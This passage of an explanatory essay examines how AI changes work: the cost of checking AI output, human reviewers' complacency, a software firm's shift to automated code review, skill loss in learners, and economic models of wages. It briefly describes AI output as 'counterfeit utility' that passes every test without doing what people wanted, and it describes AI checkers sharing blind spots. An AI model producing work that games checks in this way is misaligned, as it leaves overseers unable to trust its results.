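Ten times as much computing power therefore makes every task ten times cheaper to automate but doesn't change the cost of checking it.

The cost of checking depends heavily on how soon mistakes show up. If the hospital's software books two patients into one slot, someone finds out within about a day. If it recommends a hip implant that wears out early, nobody may know for ten years, or about 3,650 days. If the checkers have the same wage and experience, the formula puts the cost of checking the implant at 3,650 times that of checking the booking. The checker may not spend many more hours on it, but Catalini and colleagues argue that whoever approves the implant is responsible for it the whole time. Experience lowers the cost because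 an expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it, but experts also charge more. If a surgeon with twice the experience charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more.

In the model, a firm automates a task if AI costs less than a person's wage, and can afford to check the AI's work if the check costs less than the firm will pay for safety. These two conditions divide work into four zones. Catalini and colleagues define the zones by cost, so the hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

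| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Filling cancelled appointments, where a clash soon shows up |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Ranking 10,000 patients by how long each can safely wait |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Persuading two surgeons to share an operating theatre |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Rebuilding trust among staff after a scandal |

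Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone. A firm that uses AI there saves money immediately, while any harm appears later and may fall on someone else. So if checkers are scarce, many firms may simply use AI unchecked. Economic output could then appear to boom while a growing part of it was "counterfeit utility", work that passes every test without doing what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues argue that stricter liability and compulsory insurance would give firms a reason to pay for more checking.

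They also criticise earlier models of judgment, including Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model of repeated improvement, for treating the boundary between human and machine judgment as fixed when it moves. When an expert corrects an AI, the correction can become training data for the next one, which they call the codifier's curse. They expect AI to keep acquiring judgment, which would leave checking as the scarce human contribution. A manager who can recognise a good timetable on sight may still be unable to supervise a hundred agents producing timetables.

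Their own boundary has a similar weakness. Once someone can turn a check into a test that software runs, their model counts the check as execution, so the checking that remains is human partly by definition. The model therefore can't establish how much checking people will have to do, which depends on how many checks machines can learn to carry out.

### Checks that machines can do

Mathematical proof is the clearest case in which machines have largely taken over checking. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes a proof so precisely that a small program can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones. This check requires no insight into the argument, and it is as reliable at step 40,000 as at the first step. OpenAI's model wrote computer-checkable versions of its results in August 2026, so readers could know that the proofs were valid without following every line.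 Catalini and colleagues accept such cases, which they call "easy verification". People can safely use a result without understanding how AI reached it if they can easily confirm that it is right.

So it is wrong to claim that people must always do the checking. But a proof checker is trustworthy largely because it is a fixed program, not another AI. It doesn't judge plausibility, so a plausible argument can't fool it. Catalini and colleagues warn that if one AI checks another, the two may share blind spots and agree on the same mistake. Their model assumes a heavy penalty for this, which they did not measure. Still, the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was overly generous, which fits their warning.

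A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose the hospital's software proves that a timetable never makes an urgent patient wait more than two weeks. The proof could be flawless even if "urgent" covers only patients whose doctor ticked a particular box. Someone still has to notice that the definition is too narrow. But reading a definition takes much less time than reading a 200-page proof, so machine checking could make AI's work far safer while leaving fewer people employed to check it.

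### Whether people check well

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the human's job harder. As Margondai and colleagues summarise her argument, automation leaves people with the most difficult tasks, removes the practice they need for those tasks, and requires them to monitor a machine, which people do badly. An operator might watch a chemical plant run without intervention for three years, then have to take over in an emergency. Later research on vigilance found that people pay less attention the longer they watch a system that rarely fails. More reliable AI could therefore make people worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

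Several experiments in Margondai and colleagues' review support this concern. Recruiters with a good AI assistant read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Radiologists normally read about 80% of a set of mammograms correctly, but their accuracy fell to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

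People also fail to use good advice. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These tools are now old, but better ones won't necessarily solve the problem, since the doctors already had a tool that outscored them.

Governments have nevertheless relied heavily on human checkers. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people largely can't do what these policies require, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems by creating a false sense of security. He based this on the policies' text and existing research on human oversight, and did not test how each policy worked in practice. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors and measuring how many the overseers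 catch. For example, a hospital could add 20 wrong letters to a batch of 1,000. If its clerk approved 18 of the 20, the hospital would know that the clerk's review caught few errors.

### A company that doubled its code output

The best evidence on what happens to checking when AI greatly increases output comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (code changes submitted for review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times the earlier level. The range is wide because part of the rise happened across all developers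 at once, so the data can't show whether AI caused that part.

The company also had more people writing code by then, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The company closed most of the gap with automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
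| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were probably checking more overall, even though they commented on a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

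The decline in human review had no obvious effect on quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, the human reviews may never have caught much, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Catalini and colleagues place these slow-to-appear problems in the runaway risk zone. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so they regard its productivity gain as closer to an upper bound than an average.

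*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author reviewed pull requests in public AI projects on GitHub. The rate was about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI and typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people produced most of it. Among "fleet operators", a group associated with especially heavy automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

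Reviewers are using AI to keep up. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. AI may let one person review more code well, but a developer may also be using AI to check an AI's comments on code that AI wrote. If all three systems miss the same flaw, the developer may too.

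### Taking the blame without having control

A person who can't check a system properly may still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

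One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots responded wrongly. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. But because of automation, pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take control when they most needed that practice. Elish argues that people tend to assign responsibility by an older idea of who is in control, even after control has moved elsewhere. She doesn't argue that operators are never at fault.

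This makes accountability a weaker argument for the prediction than it may seem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep a role partly because societies can insist that someone answers for what software does. Catalini and colleagues go further and expect firms to pay experts well for guaranteeing AI's work. An expert who can inspect the work, refuse to sign and buy insurance against mistakes has a real job. The hospital's clerk would also count as someone who checks AI's work, but if the clerk has to approve 400 AI-written letters a day, at little more than a minute each, and gets into trouble for delays, the clerk is mainly there to take the blame.

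### Where the next checkers come from

Even if today's experts check AI's work well, they will eventually retire. Catalini and colleagues argue that routine work trains the next generation of experts, so automating it also removes their training, a problem they call the missing junior loop. A junior analyst who cleans up hospital data for three years learns which records are usually wrong, and later uses that knowledge to catch an AI's mistakes.

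Their simplest version of the idea is an equation for how a person's experience changes:

change in experience = time on ordinary work + time on practice − (rate of loss × experience)

Experience stops changing when the gains equal the losses, which gives:

long-run experience = (time on ordinary work + time on practice) ÷ rate of loss

Suppose an analyst spends 40% of the time on ordinary work and none on practice, and loses a tenth of accumulated experience each year. Experience settles at 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4. If AI takes over three-quarters of the ordinary work, experience settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1. Under the earlier formula, checking with a quarter of the experience costs four times as much at the same wage. To return to 4, the analyst would have to spend 30% of the time on practice that produces nothing the hospital can use.

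The equation leaves out what people learn from checking. That seems too pessimistic, since He and colleagues describe code review as a way for developers to pass on knowledge as well as find faults. A trainee could learn a lot by predicting which clinics will overrun under an AI's timetable and then seeing what happens, but will learn very little by silently approving it. Silent approval was what grew most among the reviewers at the software company.

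Jason Furman provides a detailed example of the problem. He was a junior economist in the 1990s at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house think tank, and chaired it from 2013 to early 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that AI could now do 95% of his junior job if senior economists directed it. He had analysed data, written short memos, and worked on forecasts and speeches. The other 5% included fetching a new tie for his boss, the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Furman thinks about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it.

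He doesn't think AI could have replaced him as chair, because the job was mostly attending meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to other economists. He stresses that whether AI can replace someone has little to do with talent or seniority. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, may be safer than senior economists at his old council, who mainly write and analyse.

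Furman's account only partly fits the prediction. The people who remain would direct AI and question its results, but he thinks their jobs are protected largely by the need to persuade other people in person. His account also raises the question of how anyone would become qualified for this work. He writes that he wouldn't be the person he is today without his intensive junior job and the mentoring that came with it. He thinks AI could do that job, yet the experience helped prepare him for the work he thinks AI couldn't do. His essay is a thought experiment that, as he warns readers, contains almost no data, but he has done both jobs.

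### Evidence on losing skills and failing to learn them

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skills comes from a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. According to Margondai and colleagues, these doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards.

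That would be a serious loss, but critics have found important weaknesses in the study. The patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, and other measures, including the detection of more advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. The study is best treated as a warning that should be tested in a proper trial. Research on airline pilots suggests more specifically which skills people might lose. Automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The prediction that people will become problem solvers relies on similar skills.

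Trials with learners provide stronger evidence, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many of them. In the best known, Bastani and colleagues divided about 1,000 high-school students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had no AI, one had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and one had GPT-4 with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students who got hints did 127% better in practice, and their exam results showed no detectable harm.

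Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among people who already had jobs. In this Anthropic study, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Engineers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The engineers with AI weren't significantly faster on average. Anthropic notes that people will need coding skills to catch errors and oversee AI.

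Engineers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. However, the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions. The trial also measured learning from a short exercise, so it doesn't show what the engineers would know after a year in the job.

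Fan reports that in trials with a total of 1,222 participants, people who had used AI later did worse without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. However, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. These contests may select for people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising.

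Although some trials find that AI harms learning, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI during a study session did better on a test without it. They gained about a quarter more from the session than other students did, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the rules on the first test reduced the estimated gain but didn't eliminate it. Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, whereas they can leave that decision to a chatbot.

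These results suggest that AI harms learning mainly when it does the thinking that the learner needed to practise. An employer may still prefer that people use it this way, because the work gets done now and the loss of skill appears later. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) examines this conflict. In its model, workers gain skill through effort and lose it at a steady rate, and better AI lets them make less effort. Under some conditions, the eventual loss of skill outweighs AI's immediate benefit, and a workforce with better AI ends up less productive than it would be with worse AI.

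### Replacing apprenticeship with practice

The main reply is that people don't have to learn through routine work. Pilots train in simulators for engine failures that most will never experience, and AI could make similar practice available for many other jobs. The hospital's trainee might build a timetable for a simulated clinic, see it fail when two surgeons call in sick, and try again. In a month, the trainee might face more crises than the real hospital has in a year. Catalini and colleagues themselves think AI coaching could teach people faster than traditional apprenticeships do and help them discover earlier what they are good at.

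There is some evidence for this. Fan describes a trial with 968 participants in which people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large gain. People did the task and AI checked it, the reverse of the roles predicted for the workplace. The hints in Bastani and colleagues' trial also show that changing the AI's instructions can remove much of the harm without a new model.

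Leaving everything to the learner doesn't work well either. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who got direct feedback from AI had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who got only questions to reflect on. A mixture of the two worked best. A good AI tutor would therefore have to judge, as a good supervisor does, how much help each person needs.

If simulated practice replaces apprenticeship, somebody has to pay for it. A junior analyst used to earn a salary while learning because the routine work was worth something to the employer. If AI does that work, the training produces nothing to sell, and an employer may hesitate to fund it if the analyst could then leave for a competitor.

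The other drawback is that a simulator can bring people up to the limits of existing knowledge but can't prepare them for a problem that nobody thought to include. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that if someone can simulate a task perfectly, AI can learn it in the same simulator. People would still need experience of real cases to learn to handle unforeseen problems, perhaps by doing some work themselves that AI could have done faster. No one yet knows how much they would need, because the trials lasted a semester at most, and it takes years to become the kind of expert who can catch a subtle mistake.

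## Whether there would be enough work, and at what pay

Premise 5 is that the economy needs plenty of people to find, frame and check problems, and that this work pays decently. Suppose AI takes over most of what the hospital's 40 analysts and planners do. The hospital might need only four people to decide which queues to shorten and to check the new timetables, or it might find enough worthwhile improvements to need all 40. Even then, it might pay them less than before if AI could do much of their remaining work for a few dollars. In economists' several models of these outcomes, the results depend mostly on what is still scarce once AI is good and cheap.

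### Passing problems up to an expert

In many organisations, less experienced people deal with whatever comes in and pass on what they can't solve. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a standard model of this arrangement, in which "workers" try each problem first and "solvers" help with the ones workers can't solve.

A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems that person can solve. A solved problem is worth 1 and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Each request for help costs the solver a fraction, h, of the time that a worker spends on a problem. Workers pass on a share 1 − z of their problems, so one solver can support this many of them:

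number of workers = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Suppose patients phone the hospital with complicated questions about their referrals. Each clerk can settle 60% of the questions and passes the other 40% to a senior colleague, who spends a quarter as long on each one as a clerk does. The colleague can then support 10 clerks, since 1/(0.25 × 0.4) = 10. If the colleague can settle 90% of all the questions, the team settles 90%, up from 60% with clerks alone.

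In this model, AI can be either a worker or a solver. If it knows about as much as the workers did, firms use it as a cheap worker. The AI workers need help with problems they can't solve, so demand for solvers rises and the best human workers become solvers. The prediction then comes true, at least in the sense that people solve the problems AI can't. But once AI improves enough to know as much as the solvers did, firms also use it as a cheap adviser, and the least knowledgeable human solvers go back to being workers.

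An expert's pay depends on staying ahead of AI. Suppose AI can solve 60% of problems and the expert can solve 90%. Ten AI workers with one problem each would solve 6 on their own, so hiring them costs the value of 6 solutions. With the expert's help they solve 9, and the expert earns the value of the additional 3. If AI improves until it can also solve 90%, the expert earns the value of only 0.9 solutions, the same as one AI working alone.

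People whose knowledge matches AI's always lose. The most knowledgeable people gain as long as there are problems AI can't solve, because they can use many cheap AI workers to apply what they know. The least knowledgeable gain only if AI is good enough, since weak AI mainly competes with them.

These results are for autonomous AI, which can complete work without a human. Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice. This kind of AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it doesn't compete for their work, but the economy produces less than it would with autonomous AI. The trials in which weaker workers gained most, such as the one with customer support agents, tested AI that gives advice, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when AI does the work itself.

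Nobody is unemployed in the main model, because Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more problems than people and AI together can attempt. When they instead let AI's capacity exceed the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. They don't explain where problems come from, and the workers in their model only deal with problems that someone else has found.

### Moving to the questions furthest from existing knowledge

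A second model, from *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), concerns how hard the questions are. It divides people into routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, and a small number of geniuses, who can produce new knowledge. The paper examines what happens when AI geniuses become available in unlimited numbers.

Each question lies at some distance, d, from something people already know. For the hospital, predicting how long next month's hip operations will take is close to existing knowledge. Planning for a type of surgery that no one has performed is far from it. A routine worker's answer loses value steadily with distance and is worth nothing beyond a limit, q. A genius can answer any question, but the cost rises with the square of the distance:

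value of a routine worker's answer = 1 − d/q

value of a genius's answer = 1 − η × d²

The cost factor η is at least as high for AI as for human geniuses. Suppose q is 0.4, and η is 1 for human geniuses and 3 for AI.

| Distance from existing knowledge | Routine worker | AI | Human genius | Human genius's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
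| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Human geniuses are scarce, so a manager who wants the most valuable answers assigns them the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is largest. AI beats routine workers at every distance. It displaces them completely if and only if its η is at most 1/q², which is 6.25 here. AI could therefore be six times as costly as a human genius by this measure and still take all the routine work.

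At first, contracts and habits keep routine workers on the questions they already had. AI takes over some of the experts' questions, along with some that nobody could answer before, and the human experts move on to harder ones. In early evidence, then, the prediction seems to be coming true without anyone losing a job. Routine workers lose their questions only later, when managers reconsider who should do what.

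The model covers who answers which question, but not what anyone earns. It also assumes that AI never beats human geniuses. If AI's η fell below theirs, the geniuses would have no lead over AI at any distance. Even if the assumption holds, only a few people could do the work that is left, and premise 5 requires enough work for the many others.

### What becomes scarce

The economist Luis Garicano has spent much of his career on models of workers and solvers. His comment on this research, *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), starts from an apparent contradiction: AI helps novices perform better in trials, yet some data show fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to it. He argues that comparing the cost of a person with the cost of AI can't resolve this, because both costs change once AI is everywhere. What people earn then depends on whether AI is autonomous and whether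 there is enough compute (the processing capacity AI needs) to attempt every available problem.

| Situation | Who earns the income | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce | Owners of compute, and people who save or make better use of it | Everyone has work |
| Compute is abundant and AI is autonomous | Mainly the owners of problems | People who know less than AI lose their work |
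| Compute is abundant but AI needs a person | Workers | Everyone has work, and pay becomes more equal |

When compute is scarce, even a clerk who knows much less than the AI is worth employing, because every question the clerk settles frees some compute for another problem. Garicano compares this to paying people for fuel efficiency, which only makes sense while fuel costs something.

When compute is abundant and AI is autonomous, some compute sits idle and its price falls to zero, so saving it is worth nothing. Problems worth solving are scarce instead, so the income goes to whoever owns them, such as a firm with customers or a hospital with patients. Only people who can solve problems that AI can't are still employed, and their number shrinks as AI improves.

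In the last case, AI is free and highly capable, yet workers receive all the income. Each problem still needs a person to make a judgment, be accountable or do something physical, so human time is the only thing in short supply. Knowing a lot adds less to a worker's pay, because everyone has an excellent AI adviser. Garicano thinks radiologists are in this position, because unusual cases and legal liability keep a person involved in each scan.

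### The cost of turning a need into a task

But the supply of problems isn't fixed, so Garicano adds entrepreneurs who can create new ones. Turning a vague need into a task that AI can attempt costs C, which covers specifying the job, providing the right data, verifying the result and making it safe for a customer to pay for. AI then solves the problem with probability z. Since a solved problem is worth 1, z is also the average value of letting AI try.

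That value has to cover the price of the problem and the price of the compute:

price of problem + price of compute = z

If creating a problem costs less than AI can make from it (C < z), entrepreneurs keep creating problems until the price of a problem falls to C, and compute earns the rest. With z = 0.8 and C = 0.3, compute earns 0.5. Compute is still scarce, so people whose work saves it still earn a wage. If C is 0.9 instead, entrepreneurs stop creating problems, the existing ones sell for the full 0.8, and compute earns nothing. People less able than the AI then lose their work.

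A positive wage can still be very low. Suppose a worker can solve only 20% of problems and asks the AI about the other 80%. Each request uses a quarter of a unit of compute. With this help, the worker succeeds 80% of the time and so produces 0.8. If C is 0.3, the employer pays 0.3 for the problem and 0.1 for the compute, which leaves 0.4 for the worker. The table repeats the calculation for other values of C.

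| C | Price of a problem | Price of compute | Worker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In Garicano's model, wages are safe when framing is cheap and collapse when it is expensive. By contrast, the popular claim that people will earn their living by selling framing relies on it being scarce enough to command a good price. Framers can't charge more than 0.8 for preparing a problem, because nobody can make more than that from it. The closer their price gets to 0.8, the less is left for everyone else.

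The two ideas can be reconciled if framers sell their work on many more problems, since earning 0.3 on each of a thousand problems is better than earning 0.7 on each of a hundred. But this depends on people doing the framing. If AI does it, C may fall towards zero, and people would keep their jobs only because there wasn't enough compute for AI to do everything. They would then earn their living from execution, which is the opposite of the prediction.

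Garicano concludes that people share the fate of horses only if AI is autonomous, there is more compute than problems to use it on, and defining new problems is too expensive. He recommends lowering this last cost, C, through better access to data, clearer liability and easier verification. His result relies on C staying the same however many problems entrepreneurs create. If the easy needs run out and each new problem costs more to define, C will approach z and the price of compute will approach zero, even though C started at 0.3.

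### Whether human wants supply endless problems

Optimists reply that needs won't run out. Huang points to companies' backlogs of ideas, and Wolfram thinks there will always be more directions to explore. Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any job a machine does is one fewer for people. Farming employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, but the rest of the workforce has other jobs. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones.

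This history is good evidence that the amount of work isn't fixed, but it doesn't guarantee jobs in any particular occupation. Suppose AI lets one analyst do the work of five, and the price of an analysis falls by 80%. Customers have to buy five times as many analyses to keep every analyst employed. If they buy only three times as many, 40% of the analysts lose their jobs. Software employment has grown as coding has become easier because people wanted so much more software. People also ate more as food became cheaper, but not nearly enough to keep 40% of the workforce on farms.

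A want must also meet several conditions before it creates a job. Someone must be able to pay to satisfy it, and a patient who has just lost a salary wants as much as before but has less money. People need time and attention to enjoy what they buy, which may be one reason why a surge in new iPhone apps did not increase the total number of ratings. Somebody also has to turn the want into a problem that a person or an AI can work on, for less than the solution is worth. People have long wanted to be less lonely, for example, but no one has found a cheap way to turn that want into a task whose success can be tested.

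The most important question is whether the work goes to people. The clerks whom the pocket calculator replaced and the grandchildren of farm workers could move on to work that the machines couldn't do. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that wages have so far risen alongside automation, but disputes that this will continue once AI can do the new work too. Rejecting the lump-of-labour fallacy doesn't settle this disagreement, because even if there is no limit to the number of problems, the work of solving them could go to AI instead of people.

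### Work that AI could do but might leave to people

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that even if AI becomes better than people at every useful task, people might still have paid work because of comparative advantage, preference and morality.

Comparative advantage means being relatively better at one thing than another, even if someone else is better at both. Suppose a hospital has an AI system that can write 100 reports or make 20 phone calls to patients in an hour, and an employee who can write one report or make one call. In the time each takes to make a call, the AI could write five reports, while the employee could write only one. The hospital therefore gets more done if the employee makes calls and the AI writes reports, even though the AI is 20 times as fast at making calls.

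If this argument is right, the person will have something useful to do, but won't necessarily earn a living wage. Suppose the AI system costs $10 an hour to run and makes each call for $0.50. If the person needs an hour to make one call, nobody has a reason to pay more than $0.50 for that hour unless they care who is calling. This cap rises with the price of compute. If other uses of compute were so valuable that the system cost $1,000 an hour, the person could earn up to $50 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore protects pay only while compute is scarce enough to be expensive.

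Susskind recognises this weakness, and in his earlier models wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. The essay *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. No economic principle guarantees that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay above a given level.

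A preference for human workers may protect wages better, because it removes the cap. If a patient will only accept a call from a person, it doesn't matter that AI could make one for $0.50. Susskind gives three reasons for such preferences. People may value something, such as a painting, because a person created it. They may enjoy seeing other people push their limits, which is why chess remains popular although computers play it far better. Or they may want someone to feel their distress as well as recognise it, which he thinks AI can't do unless it becomes conscious.

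The economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift towards work of this kind as AI makes other things cheaper. According to Garicano's essay *The task is not the job* (2026), Imas's examples include nurses, teachers, therapists, personal chefs, craft brewers and live performers. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people would pay extra for something because others couldn't have it, but only half as much extra if a machine had made it.

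Tastes can change, though. Susskind doubts that people will keep insisting on a human doctor if AI becomes much better at diagnosis, and he thinks they may develop a taste for things made by AI. The jobs in Imas's list also have little to do with the prediction that people will become problem solvers. People may pay a craft brewer for beer that AI could have made, but that doesn't make the brewer a problem framer. A large market for human company could therefore keep people employed even if the prediction is wrong.

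Susskind's last reason is that people may think a human ought to do certain things, such as sentence a criminal or decide whether to fire a weapon. He argues that this limit holds firmly only if it doesn't depend on results, because someone who wants human judges just because they make fewer mistakes should change their mind once AI makes fewer. As with the hospital board's right to decide, the amount of work this protects depends on how often a human has to act. For example, thousands of judges would be needed if a human judge had to hear every case.

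### Wages when compute can do all essential work

The economist Pascual Restrepo goes further and asks what long-run wages would be if compute kept growing and AI could do every kind of valuable work, given enough compute. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, which might include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance.

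Restrepo shows that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so any bottleneck work left entirely to people would hold back everything else, and its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile. His examples of bottleneck work include decision-making and science, which are close to the work that people are predicted to keep. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the compute.

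Once AI can do a person's work, the person earns the value of the compute that the work saves:

pay = compute needed to do the same work × value of a unit of compute

If it takes 20 units of compute to replace an hour of the hospital planner's work, and each unit would produce $2 of something else, the planner earns $40 an hour. People whose work firms don't automate earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate it. If AI becomes twice as efficient at everything, the planner's pay doesn't fall, because the work then takes 10 units of compute but each unit would produce $4 elsewhere. Pay falls if AI improves faster at planning than at other work.

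But the $40 doesn't grow with the economy. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. When the economy also has 100 units of actual compute, workers receive half of all income. When it has 9,900 units, they receive 1%, although their pay hasn't changed. In the long run, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) approaches zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo's title refers to a further loss. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but his future economy would hardly be affected.

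He also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, which seems to contradict the $0.50 wage. He reasons that people could always set up a zone without AI, where they worked for one another and produced as much as they do now. If they would earn less than that in the wider economy, moving to the zone would raise total output. But total output in a competitive economy is already as high as it can be, so workers as a group must already earn at least what they would in the zone.

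This argument has two limits. It applies to total wages, so some people could lose a great deal while others gained more. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. The zone would need land and energy, and data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo thinks this risk is limited because AI would help expand the supply of energy and land. He also points out that wages and rents together would still rise, but someone who owned no land would get none of the rent. The comparison with horses is weakest here, because people, unlike horses, can own land and vote on who may use it.

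Pay could fall suddenly on the way to this future. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better algorithms, a person's pay can drop overnight once AI can do every task that person can do. People whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn large premiums, though these may not last.

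### Why messy jobs might last

These long-run models assume that AI can take over work piece by piece, or all of it. The best case for lasting demand, made by Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu in their book *Messy Jobs* (June 2026), challenges this assumption. They argue that a job is protected by how tightly its tasks are connected, not by how difficult they are. Garicano likes to point out that chess is extremely hard for people but was among the first things computers mastered (Owens, 2026, *Take the messy job*).

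*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models the theory as a job with two tasks. If separating the tasks is cheap, the bundle is weak, and AI takes one task while the person keeps the other. If separating them is expensive, the bundle is strong. AI helps with one task, but the person still provides the whole service and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

In *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle may be strong:

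- Nobody can tell in advance which task will come up. A routine call to customer service may turn out to involve a much more delicate problem. Wu studied a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years and still relied on human agents, partly because switching between AI and people in mid-conversation cost too much.
- Doing one task makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
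- It is hard to tell who is responsible for the result. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, clients and regulators want someone to hold liable.

Accountants are his example of a strong bundle. A well-known 2013 study estimated a 94% probability that computers would automate their work. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official forecasters expect 5% more by 2034. They expect the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who mainly record and reconcile transactions, to fall by 6% over about the same period.

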